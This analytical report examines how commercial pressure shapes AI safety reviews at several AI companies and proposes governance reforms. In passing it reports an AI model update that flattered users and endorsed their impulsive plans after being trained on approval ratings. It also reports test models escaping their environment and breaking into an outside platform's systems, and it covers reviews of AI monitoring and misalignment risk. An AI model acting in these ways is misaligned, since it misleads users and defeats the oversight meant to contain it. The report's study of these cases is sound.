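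OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said that the testers had finished their work, though on a tight schedule, and that the company was reconsidering its approach. OpenAI also held back some of the model's audio and video features at first.

The formal procedure may have worked as OpenAI intended. Eight days after the launch, the company said that the SAG reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before deployment. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited that statement in a letter to Altman. However, a committee can hold that review on time and still have little to examine if the testers have had only a week.

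According to the Journal, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, one of the risks the company then tracked. In August, OpenAI published an assessment that rated the model's persuasion risk "medium", a level at which its framework allowed release. If that rating was right, more time might not have changed the decision. The tight schedule would still have mattered, because OpenAI would have launched the model without knowing how close the model was to the limit.

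### The over-flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two statements explaining what had gone wrong.

According to OpenAI, the update did well on automated tests, and the small share of users who received it in a trial against the existing version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the new version thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

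The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures and launched it. A daily return rate is commercially valuable, and product staff can easily treat it as evidence that a product is good for its users. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch and did not identify who made the decision, so the role of ChatGPT's product leaders is unclear.

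For the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. It believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI therefore used its users' approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, so that evaluation could not reveal whether training on approval had been a mistake.

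This complicates the case for inviting commercial leaders to bring usage logs to a review. The logs may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. The part of the job that OpenAI could measure easily got more weight than the part it could not, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees with several tasks.

The SAG was probably not much help in this case, because flattery was not among the three areas of severe risk in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published ten days earlier. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the numbers looked good. That would give testers more influence over ordinary updates, although someone would still have to decide when their doubts were serious enough to block a launch.

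### The dispute over adult content

In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, as part of a policy of treating adult users like adults. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters in December to expect an "adult mode" in early 2026.

According to the newsletter Memorandum, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements over the plan. OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any issue the executive had raised. The company said it dismissed the executive for discriminating against a colleague, which the executive denied.

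The public evidence does not establish that the objections contributed to the dismissal. If they did, this would be a case of control over a reviewer's job. The plan was also commercially attractive, since some customers would presumably pay for adult content, but no public document shows that expected revenue decided the matter.

Like Simo, the executive worked on the product side. Product policy staff write the rules for what a product may do, and can learn early how people might misuse a new feature. A rule barring all product staff from a review body could therefore exclude critics as well as supporters. However, a critic from product would be in a weak position on the body, because the commercial side of the company would control their job.

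### The reorganisation of July 2026

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported on July 11 that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

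The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

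The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI does not dispute that. The two sides disagree about whether a team has been "disbanded" when different people are responsible for each of its subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

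TNW gives a reasonable argument for spreading the work out. Colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and the team's members may know less about a model than the people building it. Experts in biology or cybersecurity could notice problems earlier if they worked beside the engineers. But there may then be no single team that sees how several moderate risks combine, and the experts may find it harder to criticise a model that their closest colleagues have spent months building.

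In terms of the three lines model, OpenAI moved the people who check risks closer to the people who create them. It did not place them under sales or product, and it has not disclosed whether it judges the research executive by commercial results. The change is therefore stronger evidence that the people who check risks became less independent of research than that they came under commercial control.

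OpenAI made the changes as it prepared for a stock market listing, and described them as streamlining. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI before leaving for its rival Anthropic in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

The timing alone cannot show that the listing caused the reorganisation. Senior people also left the commercial side that summer. Simo moved to a part-time advisory role after a diagnosis of chronic illness, and the chief revenue officer announced they were leaving after eight months. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August.

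OpenAI had already dissolved two other groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI: the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future systems under human control, and the AGI readiness team. It disbanded the readiness team in 2024 when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Rosie Campbell, a member of the readiness team, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products. Campbell could have taken another job at OpenAI but saw no opportunity to continue the same work there.

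These closures show that safety teams at OpenAI exist only as long as the leadership keeps them. None of the three teams made the final decision on releases, so closing them did not remove a veto, but it could have left the decision-makers less well informed.

### Dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

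The three replied in an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a separate explanation in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group that investigated the July incident. He says that he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still working them out.
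- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models easy to monitor. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The accounts conflict most directly over Korbak. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. The three also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

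Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were at the time. A company needs to protect its technical secrets, and a safety job does not entitle someone to disclose them. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California law protects employees who report concerns to the government or inside their company, but not those who give information to private outside groups.

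There is no evidence that a commercial leader took part, and Korbak says he lost his job in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. The case is still relevant to who controls reviewers' jobs, because remaining staff may become more cautious whatever the real reason was. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Some Boeing employees had a similar fear.

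David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the same week and explained why in The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises his argument. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the consequences of each failure grow as the technology becomes more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

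He proposes learning from nuclear power plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Operators there plan slowly and install several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If three independent checks each miss one serious fault in ten, all three will miss the same fault only one time in a thousand. This benefit depends on the checks being independent, and a launch date that rushes the testers, the SAG and the leadership can weaken all three at once.

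Nuclear engineers know a good deal about how a reactor can fail, while AI developers still discover new abilities and faults in a model after training it. Robinson acknowledges a gap in knowledge but still concludes that AI companies should learn from people who already know how to run dangerous technology. Slow planning would also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals kept launching products.

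OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving the live monitoring of its models, and making sure the models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It did not directly address the pace of launches. Because Robinson's complaint is about that pace, it concerns the fourth route of influence, but the published extracts contain no accusation that a commercial leader set a launch date against the safety team's advice.

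### Delays that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has also delayed models for safety reasons. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified on May 12, 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a model. Nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, he said.

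Kolter's court testimony is the strongest public evidence that a review body at OpenAI can affect a launch. It describes what the committee did rather than what its charter allows. The informal delays may matter even more than the formal ones. A product team that expects the SSC to ask for a missing test has a reason to run it beforehand, as in Landier and colleagues' model.

In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback would be impressive if an important launch was postponed by months, but the company would have had little reason to object to delays of a few days. The testimony also does not show how often the committee let a release proceed despite its doubts.

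The SSC has a commercial tie through its member Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Not For Private Gain describes Quora's Poe service as a major OpenAI customer, though there is no sign that D'Angelo opposed either delay. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company was the part that "ensures safety". This is a surprisingly modest description of the nonprofit's role, since the SSC belongs to it.

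In a second example, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that it would slow work on the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

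OpenAI presented the decision as an application of its Preparedness Framework, under which it had also strengthened safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology. By August 18 it required its strictest security for work involving Astra and had paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met that standard. OpenAI later confirmed that the pause had covered some of Astra's training.

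Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work, but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, three weeks after the first announcement, and released Astra on September 3. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit but objects that it was improvising safeguards for a Critical model, when the framework was supposed to set them out in advance.

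OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, as TNW points out. It could have been the SAG, the SSC, Altman or the research leaders. The slowdown therefore shows that the company was willing to accept some commercial cost for safety, but not that an independent reviewer forced it to. It is also evidence against the strongest criticism of July's reorganisation, since OpenAI could still recognise and act on a dangerous capability after spreading out Preparedness's work.

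In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and Constantin reports that it had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This looks more like an ordinary safety review working than the August pause does, because OpenAI tested a model that was close to release and decided not to launch it.

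Outside pressure was growing at the same time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) places the decision within a wider push to slow the development of more autonomous systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that earlier that month Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown and OpenAI had decided to delay its stock market listing. A company in that position might expect a reckless launch to harm it more than a late one, so commercial interests and safety could have favoured the same decision. Holding back GPT-6.1 also probably cost OpenAI less than holding back the first Astra would have, because OpenAI had released that earlier model less than four weeks before and could still sell it.

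## Disputes and staff interviews at other AI companies

OpenAI's disputes became public because people resigned, lost their jobs or had to testify. Interviews with staff who check AI products show more of their ordinary work. Most of these staff work on fairness, privacy or harmful content rather than catastrophic risks. Researchers usually don't name the interviewees' employers, so the interviews can show how commercial pressure reaches reviewers but not which companies handle it best.

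### Depending on product teams

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on 26 interviews, held in late 2019, with people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen of the interviewees worked alone on AI ethics, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their results in terms such as clicks or new users, which did not always fit. Some argued instead that fixing a problem before launch would cost less than fixing it afterwards.

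Whether a concern got attention often depended on whom the person who raised it knew. One data scientist who volunteered with an ethics team saw problems but struggled to get managers and the team to communicate, and more senior people made the decisions.

Six of the interviewees were product managers and two worked in marketing and sales, so people in commercial functions were doing some of the ethics work. They are unlikely to be typical, because the researchers looked for people already involved in ethics work. Still, their involvement is a reason not to assume that everyone in product wants less scrutiny.

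For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They found that colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but that the ethics staff had little authority and depended on product teams. Product managers controlled the time for a fairness test and the money for relabelling a faulty dataset. If the project had no money set aside, ethics staff had to persuade the product team to pay out of its own budget.

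Product teams often consulted them only after a model was trained. One interviewee recalled the typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Leaders had set the launch dates to beat investors' expectations. This is an everyday example of the fourth route of influence, control of the launch date.

Some product leaders never asked for advice. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had not needed to consult its fairness team, because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed launches against set measures. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

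The burden of proof also favoured launching. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by making it slower to use. He never saw strong enough evidence. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand before the Challenger launch.

Frequent reorganisations made it harder to do ethics work, though not necessarily by design. One intern had three bosses in three months. People whose influence depends on knowing the right product manager lose that influence when the manager moves. Another interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

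Both studies may exaggerate the problem, since frustrated staff have more reason to talk. They may also miss the worst cases. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Neither study compared the products of companies where ethics staff had more authority with those where they had less. Both largely predate the rush to release chatbots that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

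### More official jobs, similar deadlines

Ethics work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The more recent studies describe dedicated jobs, written rules, internal audits and oversight boards with members from several departments. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this should help, though perhaps at the expense of safety work that is harder to measure.

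However, more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. One practitioner quoted in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". Reviewers often had to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams, and some could check for bias only superficially. Start-ups gave the work even less support than large companies did.

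The count of 120 papers measures how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many companies deserve it. Interviewers who ask about obstacles will hear about them, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have a good view of one large company, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

Deng and colleagues also found that commercial pressure can help. Work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it, and ethics staff persuaded their leaders by pointing to the risk of breaking regulations. A sales chief who reports such demands could therefore strengthen a safety project. But customers mostly ask for protections that benefit them. A bank may insist on knowing why a model refused a loan, while few customers will pay extra to stop strangers from using the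 same model to make a pathogen.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives vivid accounts from China, drawn from interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful content. Companies usually started this testing after building the software, when serious problems would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders angrily ordered it to stop. A third tester's early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store. That tester described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

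Differences in rank made these conflicts unequal. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, so such an imbalance can arise without a sales target. On another project, the red team was made up entirely of part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said openly that the company put shareholders first and aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would focus on the least compliant.

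These are individual recollections, and five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers. Still, they include accounts of managers trying to influence a test's result while it was under way, which the American studies mostly lack. OpenAI's framework, like most others, starts from test results and cannot correct for a tester who has stopped trying.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, give a reason to think that money does not cause every failure. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, including police, researchers, and staff from companies and survivor support groups. Most were strongly committed to the cause, but they disagreed about what responsible use required. For example, some features of escort advertisements that systems treat as signs of trafficking also appear in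 advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator may want the system to flag every advertisement with these features, while a support worker may worry about surveilling people for no reason. A release committee without any commercial members would also have disagreements like this.

### Google's risk evaluation of Bard

Google had been cautious about putting generative AI into its main products before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022 its leaders declared a competitive "code red", and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of Bloomberg's article, reports that employees said the leaders expected the public to forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

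A risk evaluation later found that Bard, Google's chatbot, was not ready for launch. According to 9to5Google's summary of Bloomberg's account, Gennai overruled the evaluation, but she said the decision was not hers alone. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with further safeguards and warnings.

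If that statement is right, commercial leaders took part in the final decision on a major AI release, which is rarely documented so clearly. The statement does not show whether they knew that the reviewers had advised against launching. Someone reading a longer list of risks might reasonably conclude that the reviewers had been thorough and that the remaining problems were manageable. That conclusion is harder to draw from the sentence "this is not ready", and Gennai and Bloomberg's sources disagree about what happened to that sentence.

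Employees also said that Google had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Google replied that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles. Bard carried a warning that it might be inaccurate, and a limited launch was less risky than a full one. Because Gennai was a safety leader, a rule against commercial members would not have removed her from the decision, although it would have removed some of the people she says she passed it to.

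### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which set out what the company's chatbots could say, permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the version of the report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the passages allowing such conversations were erroneous and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

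The list of approvers includes nobody from sales or marketing, and most of the departments on it look like second-line functions. Keeping commercial staff off the list did not prevent whatever went wrong. The document alone cannot show whether the approvers missed a few lines in a very long text or knew what the company's leaders wanted.

Court documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, released in January 2026, give some support to the second explanation. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. According to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, one employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard for parental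 controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

According to the message, the chief executive made the final decision, and the leaders of the group building the product used it to end an argument with colleagues who wanted a safeguard. They did not need a vote on a safety committee to do this.

Meta's spokesman replied that the documents did not support the state's case. He said they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports both that instruction and his rejection of parental controls. The two are compatible, since a chief executive can forbid a harm and still refuse a tool that would help prevent it. The state chose which documents to present, and the published extracts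 do not give Zuckerberg's reasons, so revenue is a plausible but unproven motive.

In March 2026 a jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, the maximum penalty (Fortune, 2026). The case concerned the safety and addictive design of Meta's platforms more broadly, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the chatbots.

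### Product teams that decide when to be reviewed

Meta also changed how it reviews ordinary product updates. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025) report in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that, according to internal documents, an AI system would handle up to 90% of these assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the same team checks that it has met the requirements.

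People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. According to the documents, the team building the product decides whether it gets human review. This gives product staff more influence than a seat on a review body would, because they can keep a project from reaching the reviewers at all.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger thought some automation could be useful but too much would make reviews worse. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, had told staff that the company was "empowering product teams" and wanted to simplify decisions.

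Meta told the reporters that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

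Automatic approval of easy cases can be sensible, as with the safer mortgages in Berg's study. But some loan officers in that study found ways to avoid a second approval, even though they did not choose which applications needed one. A product team filling in Meta's questionnaire has a similar temptation, and it has more freedom to avoid review if it also decides when to ask for a human reviewer. Meta's audits could catch this if the auditors check the team's answers against the product, and not only whether the AI system responded correctly to those answers.

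### A closed team at Microsoft and a late restriction at xAI

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft had already moved most of its members elsewhere in a reorganisation the previous autumn. In a recorded meeting about that reorganisation, John Montgomery, a vice-president in charge of AI, told staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

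An executive gave the reason at the time, so this is more direct evidence of a commercial motive than exists for OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026. The evidence is clearer for the first cut than for the closure, which came during company-wide layoffs. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and that it had increased the number of people doing this work there and in product teams. The closed team could advise but had no veto. Its loss probably mattered most early in product design, when interviewees in Ali and colleagues' study found advice most useful.

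At xAI, the public dispute came after the release. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X, the social network xAI owns, used xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, apparently of minors. CNN reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had earlier objected internally to restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around that time. CNN did not establish that they left over the restrictions.

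Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that people who used it to create illegal content would face consequences. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. After regulators in several countries intervened, it said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI has not explained who approved the original feature or whether anyone reviewed it. Musk was in charge of the product, the company and the safety staff, so there may have been no separate commercial leader for a reviewer to resist.

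### Anthropic and the pressure of competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, committed the company to stop training or releasing a more capable model if it could not make the model adequately safe. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if rivals kept going. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

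A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops, customers and researchers may move to less careful ones, and the public could end up facing more risk. A promise that would backfire if kept is also a poor safeguard. But nearly every developer can say that its rivals are less careful, so a promise with this exception may never stop anyone. The old promise was also useful before any pause, because it gave reviewers a rule to cite when a launch date was close.

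Kaplan works in research rather than sales, and competition can influence a safety decision even when no commercial leader takes part. A chief scientist who believes the company must stay at the frontier to do any good will find many of the same reasons to release a model as a head of product, and removing launch bonuses won't change that belief.

The new risk reports at least give outsiders something to check. METR (2026), the evaluation group that also investigated OpenAI's July incident, examined part of one in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the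 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The company's reviewers reached a conclusion that outsiders broadly shared, but the outsiders found the reviewers' reasons weak. Relying on weak reasons could become dangerous with a more capable model, because METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer hold. None of this shows that commercial pressure weakened the report, since evidence on that question is hard to produce even with unlimited time. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them.

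### Products held back

In April 2026 Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it could have sold more widely, to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Those organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

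Anthropic gave up some sales through this restriction, though it has not said how much. It also gained publicity and closer relations with important customers, so the commercial cost may have been smaller than it looks. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This product engineering ended the delay to wider sales after about two months.

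Google may have lost more by being cautious before ChatGPT than Anthropic did by imposing its restriction. Google had done much of the research behind generative AI, but a competitor released the first popular chatbot. Employees attributed this partly to ethical concerns, although Google also had commercial reasons not to disrupt its profitable search engine. It abandoned its caution within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic believed it was ahead when it imposed its restriction, and a company that is ahead loses less by waiting two months than one that is trying to catch up.

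## Proposals for separating safety authority from revenue

Meta's safety staff lost their argument over parental controls without any committee voting on it. Changing a review body's members would not have helped them, though a right to appeal to the board might have. Reform proposals can therefore usefully be sorted by the route of commercial influence each would block. Most borrow from banking, aviation or medicine, and there is no public evidence that any AI company has compared them.

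### Who sits on the body

The most direct proposal is to bar commercial leaders from membership in safety review bodies. The SEC's rule for credit rating agencies is the most complete model because it covers influence as well as membership. An AI company could exclude anyone who sells, markets or manages the product under review, anyone who earns a bonus from its launch, and anyone who reports to one of these people.

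The drug panels suggest that the benefit could be small. Lurie and colleagues recounted 43 results without the advisers who had financial ties, and none changed, although an employee depends on the company far more than those advisers did. A critic could also object that the rule targets the wrong people, since research chiefs often want a release as much as product chiefs do, and everyone on the review body may hold shares. But outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company follows a ban on particular jobs, and the company can limit reviewers' bonuses and shares separately.

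A milder version lets commercial leaders speak but not vote. The FDA treats industry representatives this way, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model supports it. The head of product would bring usage logs, explain what the safeguards can do and answer questions. The members would write down their own risk estimates beforehand and discuss the case after the head of product left. The bank Berg studied divided the work similarly, and review there cut mortgage defaults by more than half.

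However, a witness who outranks the reviewers may influence their decision without a vote. If the head of product will approve the safety lead's budget next month, the lead has a reason to agree. This design therefore works only if the company also protects the reviewers' jobs and pay.

A company could instead give the work to an ethics board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that the board could be part of the company or a separate legal entity under contract. It could review a model before release, much as an institutional review board reviews research on human subjects. It could also commission an outside review if the company's own review looked weak.

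The board could also advise the directors on how the company makes money, including its partnerships and choice of investors. Schuett and colleagues warn that new investors who care more about profit could gradually shift a company away from safety. This proposal would involve safety advisers in commercial decisions and could affect a launch long before the company sets a date for it.

Ethics boards have a poor record when companies can ignore them. Google closed an external council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. Making a board's decisions binding could stop companies from ignoring it. Meta's Oversight Board has this power over content on Facebook and Instagram, though removing or restoring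 a post usually costs a company much less than delaying its main product. An extra board can also make other teams less careful if they expect it to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues think that clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce this effect.

### The case for keeping product leaders as members

A review committee can ask for a better filter, but product engineers have to build it, and the head of product decides what other work they drop. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often had to persuade product managers to spare the time and money for a fix. A head of product who has voted for a month's delay, unlike one who appeared only as a witness, has in effect promised the engineers' time for that month and would find it awkward to move them to another project the following week.

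Product leaders also know the users. A product leader who appears as a witness can share much of this knowledge, but mostly in answer to questions the members think to ask. A product leader who is a member and reads every paper might notice that the rest of the committee assumes a filter covers all customers, when the company sells one version without it.

The strongest argument against separation is that product teams may bypass a review body that excludes them. These teams often control what reviewers see and when. Loan officers in Berg's study and product teams at Meta both had ways to avoid review, and separating Boeing's certification unit made some employees hesitant to talk to its members. A product team might be more willing to bring a doubtful case to a committee if the team's own leader helped make the decision.

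These are good reasons for commercial leaders to work closely with the committee, but weaker reasons to give them a vote. If nobody can switch on a new model without the committee's signature, a product team's main way to bypass the committee is to claim that the model is not new, and the company can have someone outside product decide whether it is. The company can also secure engineers for safety work without giving commercial leaders a vote, by requiring the head of product to sign a plan for each safeguard.

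A company that still wants a product leader on its safety review body can limit that person's influence by having the body decide by majority vote and giving the chair to someone else.

### Reviewers' jobs, budgets and pay

Even a committee made up entirely of safety specialists can depend on commercial leaders for its members' salaries. For banks, the Basel Committee recommends that the board approve the chief risk officer's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, so an equivalent arrangement would have the Safety and Security Committee choose them instead. Reviewers would earn a fixed salary with no launch bonus, and the company would publicly explain any dismissal of their head.

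The Gujarat experiment supports this proposal. Auditors reported much more accurately when plants could no longer choose or pay them, although the researchers also added other checks. Boeing's experience shows that a new reporting line is not enough if the old supervisors still influence pay.

Shares are a harder problem than bonuses. A reviewer who holds $2 million in shares gains $100,000 if a successful launch raises the price by 5%. But a company that paid its reviewers entirely in cash might struggle to hire people who could get shares elsewhere. It could instead give them shares they cannot sell for several years, so that they would lose money if an accident came to light later.

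Independence can also isolate reviewers from the work they judge, and the job may attract fewer good engineers if it doesn't lead to other roles in the company. Rotating staff between product and safety jobs helps with both problems, within the limits that the Basel Committee sets for banks.

### Vetoes and appeals

If the chief executive can overrule safety reviewers, their role is only advisory, however well protected they are. The technical authority that the Columbia investigators proposed and the veto that some banks give their chief risk officers are stronger arrangements. At an AI company, a release would need the safety lead's signature, and nobody in management could sign instead.

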